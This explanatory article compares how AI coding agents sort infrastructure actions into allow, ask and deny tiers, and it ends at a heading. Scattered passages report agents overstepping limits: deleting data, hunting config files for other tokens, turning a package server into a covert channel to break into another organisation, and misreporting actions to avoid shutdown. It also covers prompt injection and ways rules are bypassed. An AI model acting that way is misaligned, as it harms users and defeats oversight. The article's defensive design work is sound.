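# Permission tiers for AI agents acting on infrastructure: what to allow, what to ask about and what to deny

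## What an infrastructure agent can do, and what the three tiers are for

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its instructions. An infrastructure agent works on servers, databases, clusters of machines or cloud accounts. Engineers use these agents to find out why a website is down, install updates, enlarge a full disk or move data between systems. The same access lets an agent delete the website's database, so many agent programs sort actions into three permission tiers. Actions in the allow tier run immediately. Actions in the ask tier wait until a reviewer, either a person or a second model, approves them. The program refuses actions in the deny tier, and they can't be approved at the prompt.

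The agent program is the ordinary software around the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it a harness. In Anthropic's product Claude Code, the harness gives the model, Claude, access to files and the command line, checks permissions and chains one action to the next. Claude Code is mainly a coding tool, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as able to help with anything a user can do from the command line, which covers most of the job for an engineer who looks after servers.

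### From a sentence to a changed system

Suppose an engineer tells an agent that the staging database has run out of disk space and asks for a fix. (Staging is a test copy of the live system, which engineers call production.) The agent program sends the request to the model along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. One of them runs shell commands. The model replies with a tool call, a structured message that names the shell tool and gives `df -h` as its argument. This command lists disks and how full they are.

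Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself; it only emits a request. The agent program checks the request against its permission rules and, if they allow it, passes the command to the shell. The program then adds the shell's output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies with another tool call or, once the work is done, a plain answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps, and there too the application runs the code. A few tools, such as web search, run on the vendor's servers instead, but software still performs the operation, not the model.

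A repair like this one can take dozens of rounds. The first few only read information. Later ones might delete old log files, restart the database, order a larger disk, or remove something that looks unused. Each action has to cross what *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls the execution boundary, the point where the model's request becomes a real effect. The paper describes this boundary as the only place where enforcement is possible. The three tiers are checks at this boundary.

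### What the commands reach, and with whose rights

A shell command is a line of text that the operating system's command interpreter runs, such as `rm old.log`, which deletes a file. A cloud service call is a request sent over the network to a provider such as Amazon Web Services to create, change or delete something in a customer's account. The two overlap because providers supply command-line programs that make these calls. For example, an engineer can run `aws ec2 delete-volume` on a laptop to delete a storage volume in Amazon's data centre.

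A volume is a disk that a customer rents from a cloud provider. It exists separately from the server that uses it, and often stores a database's files. A snapshot records the contents of a volume at one moment, so that an operator can later create a new volume from it. A backup is any copy that someone keeps to restore data after a loss. A snapshot can serve as a backup, but only against losses that don't also destroy the snapshot. If one account controls both the volume and its snapshots, a mistake in a single session can delete them all.

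A credential is a key or token that a service accepts as proof of the right to act. When a request arrives, the service checks it against the rights attached to the credential. The service never receives the engineer's instruction to the agent, so it cannot check the request against that. An agent that holds an administrator's key therefore has an administrator's rights for as long as the key works, even if its task is to look up last month's bill.

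Agents get such broad credentials mostly because handing over an existing one is quick. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article from the US standards agency NIST, describes the common cases. A long-lived API key gives broad access to a service and doesn't verify who is using it. A bearer token may carry some limits, but it works for anyone who presents it. An agent that runs under an engineer's account can impersonate the engineer. The Japanese technology site @IT similarly notes in *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* that agents on developers' machines work with the user's file rights and inherit the user's cloud credentials, deployment tokens and connections to production databases.

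Broad rights also let other people act through the agent. Six cyber security agencies from five countries give an example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company gives an agent wide write access so it can install patches. Someone outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions let it delete the logs even though the person asking has no right to. Security engineers call this a confused deputy.

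NIST points to narrower credentials, such as tokens that expire quickly and cover only one service or a few operations, and the six agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires. If the credential doesn't cover deleting volumes, the cloud service rejects a request to delete one even when the agent program has let it through. Permission tiers matter most where nobody has narrowed the agent's credentials, which seems to be common at present.

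### Why an agent takes a harmful action

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

An overeager action is one meant to help with the task that goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In another, an agent hit an authentication error during a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens that might work. The second incident weakens the case for relying on narrow credentials alone, because an agent may find a broader one in a nearby file.

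*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem of authorisation rather than capability, because users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent can finish the job and still do damage along the way. *SNARE* (2026) tested four agent programs and five models with harmless requests, in scenarios designed to provoke overeager behaviour, and found it in 19.51% of tasks. The rate in ordinary work is probably well below that, but the result shows that the behaviour can occur without an attacker.

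In Anthropic's list, an honest mistake is a wrong belief about the blast radius, meaning how many systems and people, and how much data, the action can affect. For example, the agent may mistake a shared resource for a test one. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) retells a developer's account of such a mistake. The developer had asked Claude Code to rebuild a test folder, which was meant to allow changes without touching the real files. The folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary directories but lead somewhere else on the disk, in this case to the live work. Clearing the folder should have removed about 7,300 files, but it also removed 48,218 live ones in 103 seconds. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, including the stored history from which the developer might have recovered earlier versions.

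In a prompt injection, an outside attacker plants text in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the text redirects the agent. This can happen because, in the loop described above, the results of tool calls enter the same conversation as the user's request, and the model may follow an instruction found in either. How often these attacks succeed varies greatly between models. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In modes that skip permission prompts, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% on average against Anthropic's then latest models.

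The last cause is a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every release for it. Two months later, however, the six agencies noted that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, including misreporting their actions to avoid a shutdown. They also described a milder failure that falls between Anthropic's categories, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots.

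An agent program does not have to identify which of the four causes it is facing, because blocking the deletion of a volume saves the data in every case, as Anthropic points out. The cause matters more to someone choosing which other defences to add. Clearer instructions may restrain an overeager agent, but they would have done little for the developer with the junctions, whose agent was apparently clearing the folder it had been told to clear.

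### What each tier prevents

UT Austin's course handout *Permissions and sandboxing* separates two things any permission system has to define: what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Credentials and sandboxes (limits on files and network that the operating system enforces) determine what the agent can touch. The allow and ask tiers determine when it must ask, and the deny tier helps determine both.

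The allow tier prevents needless interruption. In the staging example, `df -h` changes nothing, and an engineer asked to approve it would learn nothing from the prompt. Claude Code runs file reads, text searches and a fixed set of read-only shell commands without asking. Users can add their own entries, and the Austin handout suggests `git status`, which reports the state of a code repository. Fewer prompts also improve safety somewhat, because people pay less attention when they are asked to approve many routine actions, a problem known as approval fatigue.

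The ask tier is for changes that may be right or wrong depending on context that a rule can't capture. Restarting the staging database is harmless at night but disruptive during a colleague's test. In one incident Anthropic reported, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The command was valid and the user had asked for a cancellation, but only the user could say whether it was the right job. In another incident, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control. Granting that role is sometimes correct, so always denying or always allowing it would be too blunt.

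On most individual and team plans, Claude Code now uses a second model by default to review actions, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The six agencies want a system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

The deny tier prevents losses that no approval given in the moment should be able to cause. An engineer who approves an action at the prompt decides quickly, in the middle of other work, after looking at a line or two of text. That is reasonable for a restart, which the engineer can repeat if it goes wrong, but not for deleting the only copy of a customer database. There may also be no time to stop a deletion once it is approved. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in April 2026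 a Claude agent deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds by deleting a volume at the hosting provider Railway.

People may still need to perform an operation that the agent is denied, such as retiring a company database. Claude Code's automatic mode has "hard denies", which its reviewing model is never supposed to approve, even when the user asks. The built-in example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave that mode or type the command personally. The refusal moves the decision out of the agent's session, so that a person has to carry out the operation deliberately.

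Sources differ on which actions an agent should ask about and which it should be denied. The six agencies recommend deny lists as hard constraints, but they would allow some permanent deletions with human approval. They include deleting critical records among the actions that need approval, and they would hold requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them.

### Why a rule is different from an instruction

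An engineer who wants to protect volumes can write "never delete a volume" in a file that the model reads at the start of each session, or give the agent program a deny rule for the volume-deletion command. The written instruction becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next tool call, and it makes a deletion less likely. A permission rule pairs a pattern with a decision, and the program applies it after the model has produced the call. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't affect what the program allows. In Claude Code, a matching deny rule also takes precedence over any allow rule.

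*ContextCov* (2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories with instruction files for agents. It describes these files as passive text that agents can violate, for instance when a long conversation dilutes the instructions. According to @IT, an agent from the coding service Replit erased a production database after the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had told it eleven times to change nothing.

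Developers who build software around models also rely on instructions. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined the constraints that such programs place on their models. It found that 67% of those imposed at the prompting stage exist only in the prompt, and the program never checks whether the model complies. Some of these would be hard to check, but 268 of the prompt-only constraints, spread over 27 systems, were rules about form that ordinary code could have checked, such as the maximum length of a list or the exact set of permitted names. The developers also did not reserve firmer controls for the calls that mattered most. Where a model's output fed into a decision, 20.5% of constraints were prompt-only, against 22.1% elsewhere.

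Instructions are still useful. In one test from *Overeager Coding Agents*, summarised in the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code took no overeager actions when the prompt stated the authorised scope. When the researchers removed that statement, the rate rose to 17.1%. Such a statement is easy to write and worth including if it has that much effect. But the effect depends on the prompt including it, and the survey suggests that the agent was matching the statement's wording rather than working out the limits of the task.

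*Subjects, Not Authors* recounts an incident in July 2026 that bears on both kinds of control. OpenAI was testing agents in an environment without direct internet access and without the system prompt and reviewing software that it uses in production. The agents turned a software package server they were allowed to use into a channel between themselves, then combined unknown vulnerabilities with exposed credentials to get into another organisation's production systems. According to the incident report, the production prompt and software can cut the measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, though some attempts would remain. The agents had also got past a network restriction enforced by software, so a rule can fail too if the program that applies it is flawed.

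## How published rule systems reach a decision

Five agent programs have published rule systems: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, the open-source OpenCode, and Docker Agent, from the company behind Docker containers. Each can allow a shell command, ask about it or deny it, though the names vary (Codex calls a denial `forbidden`). The same three rules can produce different results in different programs, because the programs differ in which rule they apply when several match.

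The vendors' documentation shows how they designed these systems, but it can lag behind the software. Crosley reports in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) that OpenAI removed an approval setting called `untrusted` from Codex in August 2026. A session that still uses the setting now stops with an error, but five days after the release, OpenAI's guide still included it in a sample configuration.

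### Reading the command

Kubernetes runs applications on a cluster of machines and takes commands through a tool called `kubectl`. `kubectl delete pod web-1` removes one running copy of an application, and Kubernetes normally starts a replacement. `kubectl delete pvc data-db-0` removes a persistent volume claim, through which a database holds its disk, and in many clusters this also deletes the disk and its data.

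The engineer wants the agent to use `kubectl` freely, to ask before it deletes anything, and never to delete a storage claim. That takes three rules: allow `kubectl *`, ask on `kubectl delete *`, and deny `kubectl delete pvc *`, where the asterisk stands for any text. The deny rule looks roughly like this in the five formats:

```
Claude Code    deny: "Bash(kubectl delete pvc *)"
Codex          pattern = ["kubectl", "delete", "pvc"], decision = "forbidden"
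Gemini CLI     commandPrefix = "kubectl delete pvc", decision = "deny", priority = 300
OpenCode       "action": "shell", "resource": "kubectl delete pvc *", "effect": "deny"
Docker Agent   deny: "shell:cmd=kubectl delete pvc*"
```

In the fullest version of the procedure, the program splits a command line into its parts, strips off wrappers, compares each part with the rules, combines the results, and applies a default if no rule matches.

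A shell accepts several commands on one line, so Claude Code splits the line at `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `&` and line breaks, and runs it without asking only if every part qualifies. If it compared the whole line with an allow rule for `kubectl get *`, it would also approve the deletion in `kubectl get pods && kubectl delete pvc data-db-0`, which runs if the listing succeeds. Anthropic explains that a single denied part blocks the whole line, even inside a loop or a substitution, where one command's output becomes part of another.

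Codex splits fewer lines. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, it splits a script only if the script is a plain chain of words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a loop or a redirection (which sends output to a file), Codex treats all of it as one call to the shell program, such as `bash`. OpenAI describes this as conservative, which is true for allow rules, since a rule that allows `kubectl` can't approve a script that Codex hasn't split. But rules that forbid a command also stop matching. If the storage deletion ends with `> log.txt`, Codex treats it as a call to `bash`, and no `kubectl` rule applies.

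An administrator can cover that case with a rule about the shell itself. One sample in OpenAI's *Managed configuration* requires approval for any command that starts with `bash`, `sh` or `zsh`.

According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, OpenCode's scanner may split a line into several command strings, and OpenCode checks each one. Any deny blocks the whole operation, and otherwise any ask produces a prompt. Gemini CLI also applies rules to the individual commands in a chain. According to Google's *Policy engine*, it asks for confirmation whenever it detects a redirection, unless a matching allow rule expressly permits redirections. Docker's *Permissions* lists nine steps for evaluating a tool call, and none of them is splitting the command. Docker's wildcard also matches spaces, so a broad allow rule may not stop at `&&`.

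A wrapper is a program that runs another program. The line `timeout 30 kubectl delete pvc data-db-0` performs the deletion with a time limit, but its text begins with `timeout`. Claude Code removes `timeout`, `nice`, `nohup` and a few other wrappers before it compares the command with the rules. If a setting precedes the command, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`, a deny or ask rule for the command still matches, but an allow rule matches only if the setting is on a list of safe ones.

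Claude Code's list omits some programs that run other programs, including `npx`, `docker exec` and `devbox run`. An allow rule for `devbox run *` therefore also approves `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current directory. Anthropic advises naming the inner command in the rule. It also warns that a rule that matches a command's text covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program.

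Small differences in how systems compare a command with a pattern can change which commands a rule covers. In Claude Code, `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls` with or without arguments, but `Bash(ls*)`, without the space, also matches the unrelated program `lsof`. Codex compares commands word by word, so a rule applies only when the command's first words are exactly those in the pattern. A rule can include examples that should and shouldn't match, which Codex tests when it loads the file. Docker's patterns can combine conditions on several arguments, such as the command and the directory it runs in.

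Rules can also apply to a whole tool instead of a command. If a deny rule covers the entire shell tool, Claude Code and Gemini CLI don't offer it to the model, so the model doesn't request commands that the program would refuse.

### Which matching rule decides

Deleting the pod matches both the allow rule and the ask rule. Deleting the storage claim matches all three. The table gives the results that follow from the vendors' documentation.

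| Program | Which match decides | Deleting the pod | Deleting the storage claim | A shell command that matches no user rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Asks | Refuses | Runs if on the read-only list; otherwise the permission mode decides |
| Codex | The most restrictive | Asks | Refuses | Runs in the sandbox; asks before leaving it |
| Gemini CLI | The highest priority number | Asks, if the ask rule has a higher number than the allow rule | Refuses, if the deny rule has the highest number | Asks |
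| OpenCode | The last in the list | Asks or runs, depending on the order | Refuses, asks or runs, depending on the order | Runs |
| Docker Agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | Runs without asking | Refuses | The safety mode decides; if the user has chosen none, asks unless the call is read-only |

In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides any allow rule, however specific. If a deny rule covers `aws *`, an allow rule for `aws s3 ls` has no effect, although that command only lists stored files. An engineer who wants an exception has to narrow the deny rule. The rule list is easy to audit because nobody can weaken a denial by adding an allow rule elsewhere, but broad denials are inconvenient.

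Codex gives the same two answers, but its `allow` means something different. A matching command runs without a prompt and outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's limits on files and network don't apply. This is why a sample rule in OpenAI's documentation requires a prompt before `gh pr view`. The command only displays a proposed code change, but it has to leave the sandbox to contact GitHub.

The engineer's first rule, allow `kubectl *`, therefore grants broad access in Codex. OpenAI (2026) published a much narrower rule in an account of its own use of Codex. The only `kubectl` commands it allows are `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which inspect a cluster.

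The unexpected result in the table comes from the order in which Docker Agent checks its lists: deny, then allow, then ask. The storage claim is still safe because deny comes first, but `kubectl *` on the allow list approves the pod deletion, so the program never reaches the ask rule. Docker states that an ask entry doesn't override a matching allow rule, and advises narrowing or removing the allow rule where a user wants confirmation.

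If the engineer follows that advice and allows only `kubectl get*`, `kubectl describe*` and `kubectl logs*`, the pod deletion matches only the ask rule, but the result still depends on the session's safety mode. Three of Docker's four modes override ask rules set in its configuration files. Docker Agent still asks about the deletion under `balanced`, but refuses it under `restricted` and runs it under `autonomous`. Someone who wants a prompt in every mode has to choose "always ask" within the session, because Docker Agent treats that choice as binding.

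In Gemini CLI, each rule has a number from 0 to 999, and the matching rule with the highest number decides, so denials have no built-in precedence. With 100 for the allow rule, 200 for the ask rule and 300 for the deny rule, the engineer gets the intended result. If the allow rule has 400 instead, both deletions run. Exceptions are easier to write than in Claude Code, because a high-numbered allow rule can permit part of what a broad deny rule blocks.

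In OpenCode the position in the list does this work. The three rules can stand in six orders, and only one of them, from broadest to narrowest, gives the result the engineer wanted:

| Order of the rules | Deleting the pod | Deleting the storage claim |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, ask, deny | Asks | Refuses |
| Allow, deny, ask | Asks | Asks |
| Deny, allow, ask | Asks | Asks |
| Ask, allow, deny | Runs | Refuses |
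| Ask, deny, allow | Runs | Runs |
| Deny, ask, allow | Runs | Runs |

Moving the deny rule up one line turns a refusal into a prompt, because `kubectl delete *` then comes later and also matches the deletion of a storage claim. Someone used to firewalls that stop at the first match can easily make this mistake by putting the most important denial at the top. OpenCode tells users to put specific exceptions after the broad rule.

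None of this shows up until a command matches two rules at once, so a list copied from one program to another can look correct for weeks. In Codex, `codex execpolicy check` reports which rules match a command line and the resulting decision. Running the two deletions through such a check is an easy precaution.

### When no rule matches

Most commands an agent runs won't match any rule the engineer wrote. Claude Code runs certain read-only commands without asking, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and the read-only forms of `git`. Users can't edit this set, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command in it.

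The check also covers arguments, because a harmless command can have a dangerous option, such as `find -delete`, which removes files that `find` would otherwise only list. In Manual mode, where the user answers the prompts, Claude Code asks for approval when a `find` command contains an unquoted wildcard, because the shell might expand it into `-delete`. Changing directory and then running `git` also triggers a prompt, because `git` can execute scripts stored in the new directory.

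Claude Code's permission mode determines how it handles any command outside the read-only set. Manual mode asks the user, auto mode sends the command to a reviewing model, `dontAsk` refuses it, and `bypassPermissions` runs it. According to Anthropic, explicit deny rules apply in all of these modes, and an explicit ask rule still produces a prompt in auto mode.

When the user enters auto mode, Claude Code also suspends allow rules that would let the model run arbitrary code, such as a rule for every shell command or for anything that starts with `python`. It restores them when the user leaves the mode. Otherwise, one broad rule from an earlier session would let most commands skip the reviewing model.

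Codex used to have a list of known-safe commands too, but OpenAI removed it in the same August 2026 release as the `untrusted` setting. Codex now relies mainly on its sandbox instead. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default commands can write only to the project folder and temporary directories and can't use the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* adds that programs started by a command inherit the same limits. Codex asks when a task needs more access. Since `kubectl` has to reach a cluster over the network, it can do little without an approval or a rule. In projects the user has marked as untrusted, Codex asks about every command unless a rule allows it.

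According to its documentation, OpenCode asks for approval when no rule matches, but every agent starts with a base policy whose first rule allows every action, so some rule always matches. The other base rules make the program ask before reading `.env` files, which often hold credentials. An engineer who installs OpenCode and writes no rules therefore has an agent that can delete the storage claim without asking. Adding a rule that requires approval for all shell commands, with exceptions after it, restores the prompts.

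Gemini CLI's defaults are closer to what a cautious user would expect. They allow read-only tools and ask before running shell commands. Its `yolo` mode adds a high-priority rule that allows everything. Docker Agent labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, and the safety mode determines whether the call runs without asking. `strict` asks about every call, `balanced` runs only safe calls without asking, and `autonomous` runs everything.

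When Claude Code can't determine what a command would do, it asks for approval instead of treating the command as read-only. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. It also treats an unfinished line such as `npm test &&` as unreadable, so an allow rule for `npm` doesn't approve it. OpenCode's experimental scanner reports an error for a command it can't analyse, and OpenCode distinguishes this error from a denial.

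### When nobody is there to answer

Engineers also run agents in scheduled jobs and build pipelines, where no one is there to answer a prompt. In such runs, Gemini CLI treats every ask decision as a denial. In runs started with `claude -p`, which takes one instruction and has no interactive session, Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless an allow rule, a user's checking script or the developer's own software approves it. Since version 2.1.302, these runs begin in Manual mode unless the user sets another.

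This can break a job that worked when someone was there to approve its actions. For example, if a nightly task tries to delete a stuck pod, Claude Code in `dontAsk` mode refuses the deletion under the engineer's rules. Adding an allow rule for that one pod doesn't help, because the broader ask rule still comes first. The engineer has to rewrite the ask rule to exclude that pod.

Developers who build Claude Code into their own software can supply a function that answers approval requests. According to Anthropic, a tool call that matches an ask rule goes to this function even in `bypassPermissions` mode.

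Codex starts unattended runs in a read-only sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*. A user can widen the sandbox and set the approval policy to `never`. Codex then does what it can within those limits and doesn't ask to exceed them. A more detailed policy keeps some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects others, including prompts that come from command rules. A reviewing model can replace the person only where the policy still produces prompts. OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that there is nothing to review under `never`. Crosley warns against using the interactive version of Codex in a pipeline, because it stalls at the first approval request.

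The software driving OpenCode handles its ask decisions, though OpenCode's configured deny rules still apply. Two installations with identical rules could therefore treat the pod deletion differently at night.

For unattended use, Docker recommends its `restricted` mode, which runs safe calls and denies the rest without prompting. But allow rules override the mode, so a broad one makes an unattended run more dangerous than the mode's name suggests. The engineer's original `kubectl *` rule would still allow the pod deletion and every other `kubectl` command except the deletion of a storage claim.

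Claude Code also has a safeguard for unattended sessions. In auto and bypass modes, if the agent tries to remove the user's home directory or another critical location, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command and the agent carries on with other work. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies further attempts immediately until the user sends a new message.

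### Who can change the rules

Permission rules usually come from the user's own settings, a file in the project's repository, and sometimes settings that an administrator controls. The repository file needs the most suspicion because a stranger may have written it. Claude Code doesn't apply a repository's allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them, but it applies deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent. Codex ignores a repository's rule file until the user trusts the project. Project policies currently don't work in Gemini CLI, so a deny rule in a team's repository gives no protection.

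Users also add rules by answering permission prompts. When someone chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command in Claude Code, the program saves an allow rule for future sessions in that repository. A saved rule can cover more than the command the user approved. In OpenCode, permanently approving `git status --short` may save an approval for every `git status` command, and OpenCode advises users to review broad approvals. If the same happened with `kubectl delete pod web-1`, an approval meant for one pod could let the agent delete many others. The storage claim would stay protected, because saved approvals in OpenCode never override a configured denial.

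An agent that can edit files might try to edit its own rules. Claude Code protects its `.claude` configuration folder, so an ordinary allow rule for file edits doesn't cover most of it. Codex keeps the project's `.codex` folder read-only in its default sandbox. Either protection disappears if the user turns on that tool's mode that skips all checks.

Most of these systems give administrators final authority, but in different ways. In Claude Code, managed settings take precedence over all user and project settings, and an administrator can make them the only settings file that supplies permission rules. Codex lets administrators add rules that require approval or forbid actions, but not rules that allow them. It combines these with the user's rules and applies the strictest decision.

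When a company distributes its requirements through OpenAI's cloud service, Codex looks for a valid copy on the machine and, if it finds none, tries to download one. If the download fails, OpenAI says, Codex continues without the cloud requirements. A company that relies on a `forbidden` rule would therefore be safer installing it in the requirements file on each machine, which Codex also reads.

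Gemini CLI builds administrators into its numbering. Every rule source has a base value: 1 for the built-in defaults, 2 for extensions, 3 for projects, 4 for users and 5 for administrators. The program divides the rule's own priority by 1,000 and adds it to the base, so a user's strongest possible rule scores 4.999 and an administrator's weakest scores 5.000. (The worked examples in Google's documentation use lower base values for projects, users and administrators, but the ranking is the same.)

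An administrator's allow rule therefore beats a user's deny rule, which can't happen in Claude Code or Docker Agent. The formula also implies that a user's deny rule still applies in `yolo` mode, because the rule behind that mode is a built-in default. On Linux and macOS, Gemini CLI ignores the standard administrator folder if ordinary users can write to it. This stops users from forging administrator rules, but a mistake in the folder's permissions would disable the real ones.

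OpenCode reads an agent's own rules after the global ones, so an allow rule for one agent can cancel a global denial. A subagent, a helper that the main agent gives part of a task, also uses its own permissions, which can be broader than those of the agent that started it. Organisations can prevent this with a separate list called policies, which OpenCode applies after all rules and saved approvals. A policy can turn an allow or an ask into a denial but can't grant anything. In the engineer's example, a policy against `kubectl delete pvc *` would block the command in any of the six orders.

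Deny rules can sometimes be bypassed even where they normally take precedence. In Claude Code, a user can install an add-on called a mod that takes part in permission checks. The mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block if the machine has no managed settings and the user isn't logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan. If there are managed settings or such a login, the denial holds by default. In Codex, the command-line option `--ignore-rules` skips the user's and project's rule files in unattended runs.

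In Codex, the strictest rule applies to commands, but file permissions work differently. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a rule for a more specific path overrides one for a broader path, so a user can deny access to a documents folder and still allow access to one folder inside it. Someone who expects the strictest rule to apply to files too could easily misread such a profile.

Claude Code refuses any `rm` command that it recognises as aimed at the root of the disk, the home directory or the folder the agent is working in, even if an allow rule would approve it. Since version 2.1.311, a user in bypass mode can switch off this check by starting Claude Code with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` set to 1. Anthropic recommends doing so only in an isolated environment whose contents are expendable.

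## Theory: which operations belong in each tier

Designers of computers shared by many users faced a similar sorting problem. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles for mechanisms that control what each user and program may do, and four of them apply directly to the tiers.

### What four old principles imply

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should deny access unless a listed condition allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons. First, some objects in a large system never get proper thought, and denying access by default protects them. Second, people notice a mistake sooner when it blocks access than when it allows it. If an allow list omits a harmless command, the agent stops and the engineer soon notices, whereas a dangerous command missing from a deny list runs, and the gap may stay hidden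 until data disappears.

An unlisted command therefore shouldn't run by default. The system can ask about it if someone is there to answer, but must refuse it in an unattended run. Gemini CLI follows this principle by asking about shell commands by default, while OpenCode's base policy violates it by initially allowing everything. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, accepts a short deny list as a first step for a new team. For an agent with a terminal, he would write an allow list because the agent will always find a command that nobody thought to forbid.

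Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance. The agent program checks each tool call, but one call can start a script that sends thousands of requests to a cloud service. Only the service checks those requests, and it does so against the credential, so complete mediation depends on the credential as well as the tiers. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of systems that store the result of an earlier check, as a saved "don't ask again" does. If an engineer saves that approval for pod deletions while a cluster holds only test data, it still applies after the cluster goes live.

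Under least privilege, every program has only the rights its job needs, which limits the damage from an accident. An agent's allow list should therefore include only the operations its task requires. An agent that reports on disk space doesn't need to restart anything, so restarts should not be on its list, even if they are usually harmless.

Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit boxes, so that no single accident or deception is enough to grant access. The ask tier works this way when the agent proposes an action and a reviewer decides whether to allow it. The 1975 glossary's term for such a step is "prescript", which creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". But a reviewer who approves every request without checking it does not act as a second key. Thakker separates the keys more firmly by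 letting the agent propose an infrastructure change but not apply it. The change then goes through the same review and pipeline as an engineer's own.

A fifth principle, psychological acceptability, instead favors asking less often. People have to be able to use the protection routinely, and a program that asks about every unlisted command soon becomes tiresome. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that some OpenAI users responded by switching to a mode without enforced limits, and that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command that begins with `python`. Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. The principles don't settle how many prompts are too many or when a prompt is too weak, so answering those questions requires comparing the drawbacks of each tier.

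### A sorting rule from expected costs

The approach has a long history. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), classic mixed-initiative interfaces, in which a person and a program share the work, compare acting, asking and doing nothing by their expected utility. A simple version for permission tiers needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a request is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong request runs.
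- *r* is the chance that a reviewer stops a wrong request.
- *c* is the cost of a review.
- *h* is the cost of having a person do the job instead.

If the program allows the request, the expected loss is the chance of an error times the loss it would cause. If the program asks for approval, someone has to spend time reviewing the request, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cause losses. If it denies the request, a person has to do the work.

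```
Allow:  pL
Ask:    (1 - r)pL + c
Deny:   h
```

The right tier is the cheapest of the three. The figures below are invented and use *r* = 0.5, *c* = $1 and *h* = $30 throughout. A stateless service stores no data of its own.

| Request | *p* | *L* | Allow | Ask | Deny | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a stateless service | 0.01 | $50 | $0.50 | $1.25 | $30 | Allow |
| Resize a production database | 0.02 | $2,000 | $40 | $21 | $30 | Ask |
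| Delete a backup store | 0.001 | $2 million | $2,000 | $1,001 | $30 | Deny |

A prompt for the restart isn't justified even with a perfect reviewer, because the review costs more than the expected loss. The request to delete the backup store is the least likely of the three to be wrong, yet it belongs in the deny tier. Asking would cost more than denying unless the reviewer stopped about 98.6% of wrong requests or fewer than one request in about 34,500 were wrong.

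Whether an operation belongs in the ask tier depends heavily on how often the reviewer stops dangerous commands. In an Anthropic study, people stopped 13.6% of them. At that rate (*r* = 0.136), asking about the database resize costs $35.56, and denying it becomes cheaper.

More generally, asking is cheapest when the expected loss *pL* is between *c*/*r* and (*h* − *c*)/(1 − *r*). If the reviewer stops half of all wrong requests, that range is $2 to $58. If the reviewer stops 13.6% of them, it narrows to $7.35 to $33.56. If the reviewer stops fewer than one in thirty, asking is never the cheapest choice at these prices.

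A better reviewer widens the range of losses for which asking is the cheapest option. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewing model denied 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. If it did as well on real requests, asking would be cheapest for expected losses between $1.11 and $299. Asking about the resize would then cost $4.88, and the resize would fall well within the ask tier, but asking about the backup store would still cost $195.

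### What the formula leaves out

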